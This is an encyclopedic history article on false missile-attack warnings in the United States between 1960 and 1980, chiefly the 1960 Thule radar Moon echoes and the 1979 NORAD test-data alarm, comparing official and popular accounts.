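# False alarms from United States missile-warning computers, 1960 to 1980

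## How was the United States supposed to detect a missile attack, and who decided that it was real?

A missile-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that warns a government of incoming missiles before they land. Between 1960 and 1980 the American network produced several false alarms, meaning reports of an attack, or a possible one, when none was under way. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning screens, and in May and June 1980 a failed computer chip caused false reports of missiles in messages between headquarters. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon in response, though on some occasions fighters took off or bomber crews started their engines.

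Two headquarters matter most in these episodes. NORAD, a joint United States and Canadian command in Colorado, collected the warning data and judged whether North America was under attack. SAC, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The warnings also went to the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon and its alternate (ANMCC) at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

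### Why there was so little time

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, which Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote after investigating the alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) could arrive much sooner because the submarine might be off the American coast. The coastal radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of an SLBM, depending on where the submarine was, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once secret Institute for Defense Analyses history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues.

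Hart and Goldwater pointed out that SLBMs, besides having a short flight time, could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. Commanders therefore had to assume that the whole system would work only briefly after the first detection. After that they would depend on whatever survived, mostly aircraft already in the air.

Early warning mattered most for bombers. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos could survive an attack, but a bomber on a runway could survive only by taking off. In the early 1960s SAC kept half its bombers ready to leave within 15 minutes, and bombers still made up more than a third of the major American nuclear delivery systems in 1968. Warning also gave the President some time to think, which Wainstein and colleagues describe as its more important use by the end of the decade.

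### From one radar to a network

The first system for detecting a missile attack was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Its first radar site, at Thule in Greenland, went into operation on 30 September 1960, and sites at Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England followed. The radars could detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away. They gave close to 15 minutes' warning and rough estimates of how many warheads were coming and where and when they would land.

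In those first months, Wainstein and colleagues report, Air Force headquarters rejected planners' proposal to send ICBM data straight from the radar site to the warning displays SAC was about to get. SAC had to take the data from NORAD instead, and that decision still mattered 20 years later.

BMEWS covered little beyond the northern approaches. A submarine could fire from another direction, and a rocket could go into partial orbit and approach from the opposite side. The Pentagon filled these gaps piecemeal. It converted eight coastal air-defence radars to detect submarine-launched missiles, but did not fully finish the work until 1971. It also set up radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China, so that a rising missile would disturb the signals as it passed through the ionosphere. This "over-the-horizon" system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches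 in 1966 and 1967, within five to seven minutes of launch. The Air Force retired it in 1974.

The largest change came in 1971 with the first operational satellite of the Defense Support Program. Its infrared sensor could detect the heat of a missile's motor within minutes of launch, which increased the possible warning of an ICBM attack from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. Exercises in the 1960s had shown that national leaders would have to decide on retaliation knowing little more than that warheads were coming. With satellites, they could also hope to learn the attack's size and targets.

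NORAD began linking the separate warning systems in 1972, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records with commentary by the historian William Burr. By 1979, a new set of computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, known as 427M, handled the data from all these systems. According to another National Security Archive collection, the satellites had meanwhile made launch on warning (firing missiles before enemy warheads land) a more robust option than it had been with BMEWS alone.

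### What a launch would have set off in 1980

If the Soviet Union had fired both ICBMs and SLBMs in 1980, the satellites would have detected them first. Their data were compared with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off similar heat. Making the sensors less sensitive would have reduced false indications but risked missing a real missile, and Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem.

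Next, Pave Paws, a new type of coastal radar, should have detected the SLBMs within minutes of launch, and the BMEWS radars should have detected the ICBMs several minutes after that. The PARCS radar would have tracked the ICBMs near the end of their flight. NORAD's computers would have processed all of this data and sent the results to displays at the other three command posts.

Not every sensor depended on NORAD to reach those posts, and the alarms of 1980 turn on the difference.

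| Sensor in 1980 | What it would detect | Who received its data directly |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | ICBMs and SLBMs, shortly after launch | All four command posts |
| Pave Paws radars | SLBMs off the east and west coasts | All four command posts |
| Two older radars in Florida | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD only |
| BMEWS radars | ICBMs, partway through their flight | NORAD only |
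| PARCS radar | ICBMs, near the end of their flight | NORAD only |

For an SLBM attack, a duty officer at SAC or in the Pentagon could compare two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD, which should have agreed if the equipment was working. For an ICBM attack, he could still check the satellite data directly, but the BMEWS radar data reached him only in NORAD's version, as Air Force headquarters had decided in 1960. If he doubted that version, he had to telephone NORAD in Colorado. In June 1980, the false missiles appeared only on the displays that NORAD supplied. They came in over lines on which NORAD constantly sent a filler message to show that the connection worked.

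Using satellites and radars together is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still defines it much as the senators did, as reliance on two independent sources of information that use different physical principles. An infrared satellite measures heat, and a radar measures radio waves reflected from a solid object. Something that causes a false reading in one, such as an unusual source of heat, is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other at the same time and place. The United States could not apply the rule in October 1960, when it had one BMEWS site and no warning satellites in service.

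The rule had two weaknesses. First, it took time, because an ICBM had to climb into the radars' view before they could confirm anything. According to the figures Wainstein and colleagues give for BMEWS, that could be as late as halfway through the flight. Second, the rule protected only against sensor errors. If a computer further down the line generated a false warning, having two kinds of sensor helped only someone who could still see what each was reporting.

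### Who judged the warning

When the data were ambiguous or alarming, the four command posts conferred by telephone. They had three kinds of conference, each involving more senior people than the last.

The missile display conference was routine. Duty officers at the four posts looked at the data together, and the conference ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether there was a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It included senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assessed the threat and could take the first steps to protect American forces. The last stage, the missile attack conference, brought in the President. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

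In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The White House aide William Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that this was not unusual. But one missile's "threat fan", the range of places where it might come down judging by its direction and trajectory so far, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the NMCC therefore convened a threat assessment conference, the second stage of the warning process. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but it was unclear where that missile was going.

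Accounts differ slightly on who could call the second conference. The senators said it depended on the judgement of NORAD's commander. But in November 1979 the deputy director for operations at the NMCC called it, according to the Defense Secretary's report on that alarm, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. In practice, an officer in the Pentagon could evidently bring in the senior commanders while NORAD was still working out what was on its screens.

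NORAD formally graded its confidence that an attack was real. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says that NORAD had to supply these "confidence assessments", along with warning messages, to SAC's commander and to the National Command Authorities (the President and the Secretary of Defense). Under the 1977 procedures, an assessment of medium or high was enough to turn a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference at once. The grades remained in use after the Cold War. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives them as no, medium or high confidence in its timeline of a present-day attack, with the first report due four minutes after launch.

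Another of Odom's memoranda, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979; the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), describes a threat conference that the NMCC connected him to at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast was indicating, with high confidence, an SLBM that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to NORAD repeat that "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left. Technically, he wrote, the officer in charge at the NMCC should have opened a higher-level call to Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object turned out to be an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

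Odom added that a few weeks earlier PARCS had also reported a track with high confidence, and that the radar had correctly detected an object, but it was a piece of space debris. So "high confidence" could mean only that a radar was really tracking something, not that the country was under attack. A person had to judge whether it was an attack, and on 3 October he did so by departing from the procedure as Odom understood it.

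President Jimmy Carter rehearsed his role at least once, in a drill simulating an ICBM attack. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, later told the National Security Archive that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter did not know who most of them were.

Some of the written rules are still secret. In January 2025, a government appeals panel released *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum on how commands were to respond to missile warnings after the June alarms, but the passage that sets out the procedures is redacted.

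### Starting engines and ordering an attack

SAC could protect its bombers without waiting for any of the conferences. Until June 1980 its duty officer had a standing instruction to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The crews went to their aircraft and started the engines so that they could escape if the warning proved true. Hart and Goldwater argued that SAC's commander needed the authority to take such steps because an aircraft had very few minutes to get away.

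In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept some bombers in the air at all times with nuclear weapons on board. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that better warning allowed SAC to keep the bombers on the ground, but that it then had to raise their readiness on every warning, however improbable the warning might look afterwards. He recommended telling anyone who asked about the false alarms that the steps taken so far fell well short of keeping bombers continuously in the air.

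Precautionary actions are reversible steps that help forces survive. They include starting engines and sending up an airborne command post, an aircraft from which commanders could direct the forces if their headquarters were destroyed. Even sending up the bombers would have been precautionary, because SAC could do so without committing them to strike and, unlike missiles, they could be called back.

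An attack order was a separate decision, and only the President could authorise one. The present-day system has the same division. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a network that transmits the President's orders to the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater wrote that senior civilian and military leaders controlled all of the many further steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it on a nuclear mission. None of the officials they asked thought that one command should both assess an attack and manage the response, although there had been little or no formal study of the question.

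Equipment falsely reported an attack in 1960, 1979 and 1980. Each time, people at these command posts rejected the report before anyone asked the President for a decision.

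## How did the rising Moon look like a missile attack on 5 October 1960?

On 5 October 1960, less than a week after entering service, Thule's radars sent NORAD a warning of a possible missile attack. According to Wainstein and colleagues, echoes from the Moon appeared in one of the station's "fans" of radar energy, and the system misidentified them as a potential missile threat. But the system did not predict where any missile would land, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. A later investigation confirmed that the echoes had come from the Moon.

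According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, the rising Moon triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD's operations centre. Thule reported something crossing its lower fan and, 20 minutes later, something crossing its upper fan. Ray, too, writes that the alarm was dismissed because no impact predictions followed.

### Why the missing impact points mattered

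Thule had four detection radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Their beams swept from side to side every few seconds at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, forming two sheets of radar energy called fans. A missile climbing over the Arctic would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. The computers could use its position, course and speed to estimate its path and forecast the point of impact to within 300 miles.

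NORAD's displays were designed to show the areas where missiles had been launched and would land, and the minutes until the next impact. On 5 October the officers had the highest alarm level but no predicted target. The 20-minute gap between the fans was also too long for a missile, because an ICBM's whole flight took about half an hour and it could not have spent 20 minutes climbing from one fan to the other. Neither official history records whether anyone at NORAD noticed this, and the officers may have dismissed the alarm before the second report arrived.

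They had few other ways to check. The original plan for Thule included tracking radars, which could follow a single object and were meant to reduce false alarms, but a funding limit had removed them from the first phase. The contractor, RCA, began building one at Thule that month and finished it in July 1961. Thule, still the only BMEWS site in operation, was being calibrated and tested, and Ray dates its full automatic operation to 30 January 1961.

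### Who worked out that it was the Moon?

The official histories do not name anyone. Stone and Banner give the most detailed account of the checking in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, a history of radar work at Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT laboratory that helped design BMEWS. They write that Thule's warnings began at the lowest threat level and rose rapidly to the highest. Before NORAD could alert the President or SAC's bombers, its staff had to confirm the warning by telephone with the radar site. An Air Force captain there thought the radar was malfunctioning and asked for time to check it. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and concluded they were coming from the Moon.

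As told, the test does not quite prove that the echoes came from the Moon. Switching off the transmitter would show that the signals were echoes of the radar's own pulses rather than electrical interference, but echoes from real missiles would have stopped too. The captain could have identified the Moon by the delay, because its echoes would have kept arriving for about two and a half seconds, while those from a missile would have ended within a small fraction of a second. Stone and Banner do not say whether he noticed this. They also date the alarm to 6 September, more than three weeks before Thule went into operation, so 5 October, the date in both official histories, is more likely to be correct.

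Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the project for RCA and later worked on the American Moon programme. According to the profile, Holmes was woken at home in New Jersey, listened to a description of the signals over the telephone and realised what they were. Both stories could be true, since the captain and Holmes might have reached the same answer separately. But Time was profiling Holmes, and Lincoln Laboratory was writing about its own radars.

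No document records how long NORAD took to reach its decision. The National Security Archive says only that officers quickly realized the report was false. In Ray's account, the Moon took 20 minutes to go from one fan to the other; some retellings instead give 20 minutes as the length of the crisis.

It is also unclear how strongly SAC reacted. *Reaching for the Moon* describes airbases waiting for orders with their bombers "poised on the runways". *4-Minute Nightmare*, a 1962 report in the Washington Star about a different alarm, mentions in passing that SAC responded quickly to the Moon signal but stopped well short of war. Some crews may therefore have taken precautionary steps before SAC dismissed the warning.

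### Did Khrushchev's visit to New York count against an attack?

Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives the best-known version of the story, in which NORAD's officers rejected the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in the United States. NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, was unreachable on an aircraft, so the duty officer telephoned his Canadian deputy, Air Marshal Roy Slemon. Slemon asked the intelligence chief, Brigadier General Harris Hull, where Khrushchev was. Hull replied that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon called off the alert.

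Khrushchev was in New York that week for the General Assembly. The question would have been sensible, because a government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to leave its leader in the target country. But the exchange does not appear in either official history, in Stone and Banner, or in a Time review of a CBS television programme from the Kennedy presidency that re-created the night. In the programme's version, NORAD's commander decided against an attack after the computers showed neither a point of origin nor any points of impact.

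The website's account has other faults. It says that the stations in Alaska and England could not confirm the missiles, but the Alaska station did not start operating until 1961, and the England station until 1963. It also says that the alarm level gave Slemon authority to order a retaliatory strike, but the bombers and missiles for one belonged to SAC. The conversation about Khrushchev may still have taken place, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the missing impact points. Those missing points would have been enough to raise doubts without the conversation.

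### How a distant Moon can appear close

A pulsed radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and detects any echo. The waves travel out and back at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* has come from an object at a distance of *ct*/2.

This works only if the echo returns before the radar sends its next pulse. If all the pulses are alike, the receiver cannot tell which one produced a given echo, and the radar credits it to the latest. With a time *T* between pulses, the radar can measure distances correctly up to *cT*/2, its unambiguous range. For anything farther away:

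apparent range = true range modulo *cT*/2

In other words, the radar subtracts the unambiguous range as many times as it will go and reports the remainder.

Suppose the radar's unambiguous range is 6,000 km, which means it sends a pulse about every 0.04 seconds, and the Moon is 386,000 km away. The Moon's echo takes nearly 2.6 seconds to return, and in that time the radar sends 64 more pulses. Subtracting 64 times 6,000 km from the Moon's distance leaves 2,000 km, so the echo arrives when one from a missile 2,000 km away would.

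Those figures are illustrative, because neither Ray nor Stone and Banner give the pulse rate of the Thule radars. However, the range the radars had to cover limits the rate. Stone and Banner give a requirement of 4,800 km, and a radar cannot measure that distance unambiguously if it sends more than about 31 pulses a second. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of about 3,000 nautical miles for the same type of radar in Alaska, which would lower the limit to 27. At exactly 27 pulses a second, the Moon in the example would appear to be about 2,900 km away. Today I Found Out says the computer showed the objects at 3,500 km, which is believable, but the official histories do not confirm it.

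The sources support this explanation, although none includes the arithmetic. *Reaching for the Moon* says that pulses returning after 2.6 seconds looked on the screens just like reflections from much nearer missiles. Lincoln Laboratory's proposed fix also depended on the echo's long delay.

The radar could detect the Moon, despite its distance, because the Moon is so large. The Millstone Hill radar in Massachusetts, on which Lincoln Laboratory tried out the technology for BMEWS, was designed to detect a target of one square metre at more than 4,800 km. The Moon is about 80 times as far away as that. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the Moon's distance returns an echo about 40 million times weaker than it would at 4,800 km. But the Moon's disc covers about 9.5 trillion square metres. Even if it reflected as weakly as a target a hundredth of that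 size, its echo would be more than 2,000 times as strong as the one the radar was designed to detect.

Scientists had already received radar echoes from the Moon, and Lincoln Laboratory used Millstone in early experiments to detect it. The Air Force's 1957 requirement for BMEWS had asked for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The Moon does not appear in Ray's summary of that document, and this omission later made the case a favourite example in arguments about program correctness.

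### How engineers removed the Moon's echoes

The official histories describe the remedy only in general terms. Wainstein and colleagues call it improved "gating", a way of filtering unwanted signals out of the radar's returns. Ray calls it a permanent fix that kept echoes from the Moon out of the computer.

According to Stone and Banner, RCA first proposed a "low-perigee test". An object's perigee is the point on its orbit closest to the Earth, and a ballistic missile's path, if continued, would run into the ground. The test presumably rejected objects whose calculated paths did not come low enough. It eliminated most but not all of the false alarms from the Moon.

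In December 1960 Lincoln Laboratory sent a team to Thule, and one of its members thought of a simpler solution, which was to change the radar's operating frequency about every two seconds. By the time an echo returned from the Moon, the receiver would be on another frequency and would ignore it. An echo from a missile would return within a few hundredths of a second, almost always before the change. The interval had to be shorter than the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon, or some of the Moon's echoes would return before the frequency changed. The radar also had to avoid reusing a frequency too soon. The laboratory presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961, and the Moon stopped causing false alarms once the method was in use.

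Gene McManus, a former technician at Thule, remembered the result as the "Moon Gater". He writes in *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996) that the staff turned it on when they expected the Moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors, and that it shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half. The receivers then ran slightly out of tune, so warning lights in the monitoring rooms routinely turned yellow. McManus credits RCA's engineers with the design, but RCA may well have built what Lincoln Laboratory proposed.

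Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says that scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks. That might be true of RCA's partial remedy, but the frequency change did not reach NORAD's commander for more than three months. By April 1961 the Pentagon's research office, ODDR&E, could treat the matter as routine. Its *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961) noted that radar echoes from the Moon had been remarkable a few years earlier but were now a nuisance that had to be screened out.

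### Which details are doubtful?

The number of supposed missiles differs in almost every account. *4-Minute Nightmare* reports one ICBM, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* dozens of missiles, the CBS re-creation more than a hundred objects, and Today I Found Out nearly a thousand missiles. Neither official history gives a number. McManus writes that Thule sent thousands of threat warnings, which may explain the larger figures. The beams swept across the sky every few seconds, so the Moon could have triggered repeated warnings, and a later writer could easily have mistaken the number of warnings for the number of missiles. However, McManus probably heard the story from others, since he worked on the tracking radar that RCA had only started to build.

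Wright also writes that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. He gives no source for the figure, and the official histories contain no percentage. Ray records alarm level five, and the percentage may be a later attempt to explain what that level meant.

In some accounts, NORAD went to DEFCON 1, the highest of the five readiness levels for American forces. The official histories don't mention this change. The claim most likely comes from confusing two scales, since the highest BMEWS alarm level was five and the highest DEFCON is one.

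The most dramatic version appears in *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology from Det danske Fredsakademi that quotes Marc Ian Barasch's *The Little Black Book of Atomic War*. In this version, crews fuelled missiles, aircraft scrambled and officers put their fingers on buttons because of a radar in Greenland named White Alice. White Alice was actually a communications network in Alaska, as Ray's history shows, and this mistake makes the account a poor authority for its other details. The claim that crews fuelled missiles is also hard to reconcile with the statement by Wainstein and colleagues that SAC treated the alarm as false.

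In October 1960 NORAD worked from a three-storey, windowless building at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. An earlier plan had called for a hardened replacement by about 1963. Two accounts mistakenly place the command post inside Cheyenne Mountain. Today I Found Out puts the duty officer there, and McManus says that staff kept its doors locked for several hours while analysts looked for the cause.

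## How did a simulated attack reach live screens on 9 November 1979?

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack that existed only in data NORAD was using to test new software. Officers began to doubt the attack within about a minute, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and they formally rejected it within six to eight minutes. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post still took off in response to the alarm. NORAD spent four months investigating but never established how the test data had entered the live warning system.

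### Why NORAD tested software on live computers

NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain opened in 1966, and the command immediately began planning better computers for it, which became the 427M system. According to GAO, 427M had grown by 1981 to 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions. One part, the Communication System Segment, received messages from the sensors and sent warnings to the other command posts. The NORAD Computer System processed the missile-warning data and displayed the results, and the Space Computational Center tracked satellites.

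In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard computers of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, the network that linked American headquarters, although NORAD thought them inadequate. These computers were poor at processing data as events happened, so programmers had to write more complicated software to make them respond quickly enough. They also lacked capacity, and by 1978 NORAD had put off 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

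The Air Force had expected 427M to reach its "initial operational capability", the first formal stage of readiness, in 1976, but the date slipped to November 1981. The Air Force still accepted the system in September 1979, without acting effectively on the auditors' earlier warnings, as GAO later told Congress. When the false alarm came about two months after that acceptance, NORAD was relying on 427M to watch for missiles while programmers were still writing and testing its software.

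Some of those tests had to imitate a full-scale attack, because the programmers needed to know whether the system could handle so much data. NORAD had no equivalent computers elsewhere, so it ran the tests on 427M itself.

NORAD's officers knew that testing software on the live warning system was a problem. In December 1979 Senator Gary Hart visited the headquarters and asked why anyone had allowed development testing on the 427M computers. Lieutenant General Bruce Brown and his colleagues replied that NORAD had recommended an additional test computer, isolated from the live system. The request had failed for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive's summary of the briefing. NORAD got a separate test facility only after the alarm.

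### How the test data spread

According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was of new software for attack warning and assessment. It ran a "World War III simulation" on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial messages reporting missile launches.

The "off-line" backup evidently had some connection to the live computers on 9 November. In the report that Odom forwarded on 21 November, Harold Brown told Carter that, to prevent a recurrence, nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them.

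A device called the Message Generator Recorder failed, according to a letter to the Air Force chief of staff from Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander at the end of the inquiry (Hartinger, 1980). The device's name suggests that it produced and stored messages for the test. The simulated messages somehow entered the live NORAD Computer System. The live software processed them like real reports, so they must have lacked any marking that would have made it reject them.

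NORAD's displays then showed the attack, and 427M automatically sent the warning to SAC, the NMCC and the ANMCC. Brown described this as normal. The designers had intended NORAD's warnings to go out automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. This would save time in a real attack, but it also meant the other headquarters received the false warning before anyone at NORAD had assessed whether it was real.

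The attack looked plausible because the programmers had designed it to test how the system would handle a real one. Brown wrote that the NORAD display showed more than 200 SLBMs on their way. The National Security Archive gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which is compatible with Brown's figure if most of the others were ICBMs. No single submarine carried close to 200 missiles, so Brown's figure conflicts with the Gulf News description of missiles from "a Soviet submarine".

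According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the missiles also seemed aimed at American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, a pattern of attack that the officers had practised responding to. In October 1960, by contrast, echoes from the Moon had produced a high alarm level but no predicted targets.

Wright adds that the warning appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. But their agreement was weak evidence against one, because all four were looking at NORAD's version of the data.

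### How long the alarm lasted

Published accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. According to Brown, officers conclusively rejected the attack less than six minutes after it appeared. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data entered the live system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way.

The figures are compatible if they refer to different stages.

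| Time after the first alarm | What happened | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | Officials at SAC and the NMCC noticed anomalies | Brown's report |
| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies also began to emerge at NORAD | Brown's report |
| 3 minutes | Test data stopped entering the live system | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | Officers conclusively judged the attack false | Brown's report |
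| 8 minutes | NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. Brown connected the six-minute judgement with the threat assessment conference, and NORAD may have needed another two minutes to issue its formal statement of confidence. One of the figures could also be wrong. The Foundation's short entry gets at least one date wrong, putting the film *WarGames* in 1980 instead of 1983, but the National Security Archive also gives eight minutes.

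Even six minutes would have been slow in a real submarine attack, because the first warheads might have landed before the officers finished conferring.

The time of day is less certain than the order of events. Brown timed events from the first alarm and gave no clock time. Defense officials told reporters the next day only that the alarm had come in the morning, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), which preserves the opening of a New York Times story. UPI (2019) gives the time as 3 a.m., apparently Colorado time, which would be 5 a.m. in Washington.

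That hour probably comes from the story of a 3 a.m. telephone call to Brzezinski, which Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, told in his memoirs. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time, so a 3 a.m. call fits that date much better.

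### Why officers doubted the attack

NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Brown wrote that they correctly began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. Officers at SAC and the NMCC compared NORAD's display with their direct sensor data, and in less than a minute they found anomalies that could not have occurred in a real mass attack.

The satellites and their transmission systems were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working normally and detected no SLBMs.

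It was important to check that the sensors were working, because a satellite that has broken down or lost its link to the ground also reports no missiles. Wright mentions that the warning centre was in contact with the radar sites, whose staff could confirm that they saw no attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* implies that the threat assessment conference examined the raw data from the early-warning sensors.

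Hart asked NORAD's officers in December why they had not told the President or the Secretary of Defense at the time. They answered that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. This fits Brown's timing if "almost from the outset" means after the first minute. But they were defending their conduct to a senator a month later, and their confidence may have grown once they knew the warning was false. Brown's description of staff who at first could not identify the attack as false is probably more accurate about the opening seconds.

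Officials gave reporters a similar explanation, saying that the command posts had been sceptical of the warning and had not thought it urgent enough to notify senior leaders. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev included this failure to notify them among his complaints in a message to Carter, later published by the National Security Archive.

Wright suggests that fairly calm relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were another reason for doubt. The National Security Archive, however, says tensions had already worsened over the previous year. Political conditions may have influenced some officers, but Brown's explanation to Carter cites the sensors and does not mention politics.

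### Which forces reacted

The alarm never went beyond the threat assessment conference that the NMCC had called. The officers soon found so many anomalies that nobody convened a missile attack conference.

NORAD also alerted its interceptor forces and immediately launched ten fighters, which the National Security Archive identifies as F-106s. Gulf News reports that they came from three bases in the United States and Canada. The fighters could have intercepted Soviet bombers following the missiles, though not the missiles themselves, and they were safer in the air if their bases were attacked.

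The State Department later told NATO allies that NORAD had launched the fighters because of an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms, found that there had been no such alert. The fighters took off in response to the false attack.

The President's National Emergency Airborne Command Post also took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, but neither Carter nor Brown was on board. Brown told Carter that launching the fighters and the command post was among the problems that needed correction. Officials were already reviewing the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft.

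Accounts disagree much more about the nuclear forces. Brown stated that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any American nuclear force to higher alert. Gulf News, citing the New York Times, reports that missile bases went on "low level alert". *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains receiving warning of a massive strike, strapping themselves into their chairs and mentally preparing to launch. Wright writes that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Kimball writes that both the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert".

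Brown's statement has the most authority because he wrote it within two weeks and could obtain reports from the commands involved. But he also had a reason to present the response as limited. The same document lists points for reassuring Congress, the press and the allies, starting with the point that nobody had activated the strategic nuclear forces.

Brown's account of the bombers is also a little surprising because, if SAC's standing instruction to alert the crews on any indication of an attack already applied in November 1979, the duty officer should have sent them to their aircraft. The officer may have waited because he noticed the anomalies so quickly, or the crews may have taken some steps that Brown did not count as activation.

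The reports about missile crews are easier to reconcile with Brown's account, because crews could have received the warning and prepared themselves without anyone ordering their forces to a higher state of readiness. But "full alert" directly contradicts his account. Wright may have transferred the detail about bomber crews to November 1979 from the alarms of June 1980, when SAC did send crews to their aircraft.

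### Did someone load the wrong tape?

The popular explanation is that someone carelessly put a training tape into the wrong computer. Wright blames a technician, while UPI blames a lieutenant colonel who had access to the wrong machine and put a war-games tape into the missile-warning part of the worldwide command network. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a test disk instead of a tape.

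The first newspaper articles, based on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training or exercise tape by mistake. When a congressional committee later criticised the warning system, officials were still blaming the mistaken use of a test tape, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.

The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion. It says that software simulating a Soviet attack was already being used to test the 427M computers when it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The State Department similarly told NATO allies in November 1979 that part of a test tape had been sent out by mistake and that operator error was not the cause.

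The Message Generator Recorder may have played a tape on 9 November, since NORAD used tapes for other simulations a few months later. The claim that somebody chose the wrong tape or put it in the wrong machine is more doubtful. Brown, GAO and Hartinger all describe test data entering the live system, but none mentions a mistaken choice of tape.

Another weakness of UPI's account is that it describes the worldwide command network as having automated authority to prepare for war, including by sending up bombers. Hart and Goldwater found that only trained personnel could order any action in response to a warning.

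The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a technician had confused two tapes, NORAD could have improved its labelling or training. If the right data were running in a planned test, the danger came from the connection between the test and live computers, and even a careful operator might have caused the same alarm. Sagan argues that defence officials preferred to blame individuals or cheap components because they were reluctant to admit failings in their organisations.

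### What NORAD's inquiry found

NORAD gave the investigation to an Operations Review Board, which Hartinger compared to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents. Its members spent four months on testing and analysis. NORAD's staff briefed the Air Force and other Pentagon officials in January 1980 but delayed the written report until the board completed a final test on 14 February.

The tests did not reproduce the failure. On 14 March, Hartinger wrote to General Lew Allen, the Air Force chief of staff, that "the precise mode of failure" of the Message Generator Recorder "could not be replicated". He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

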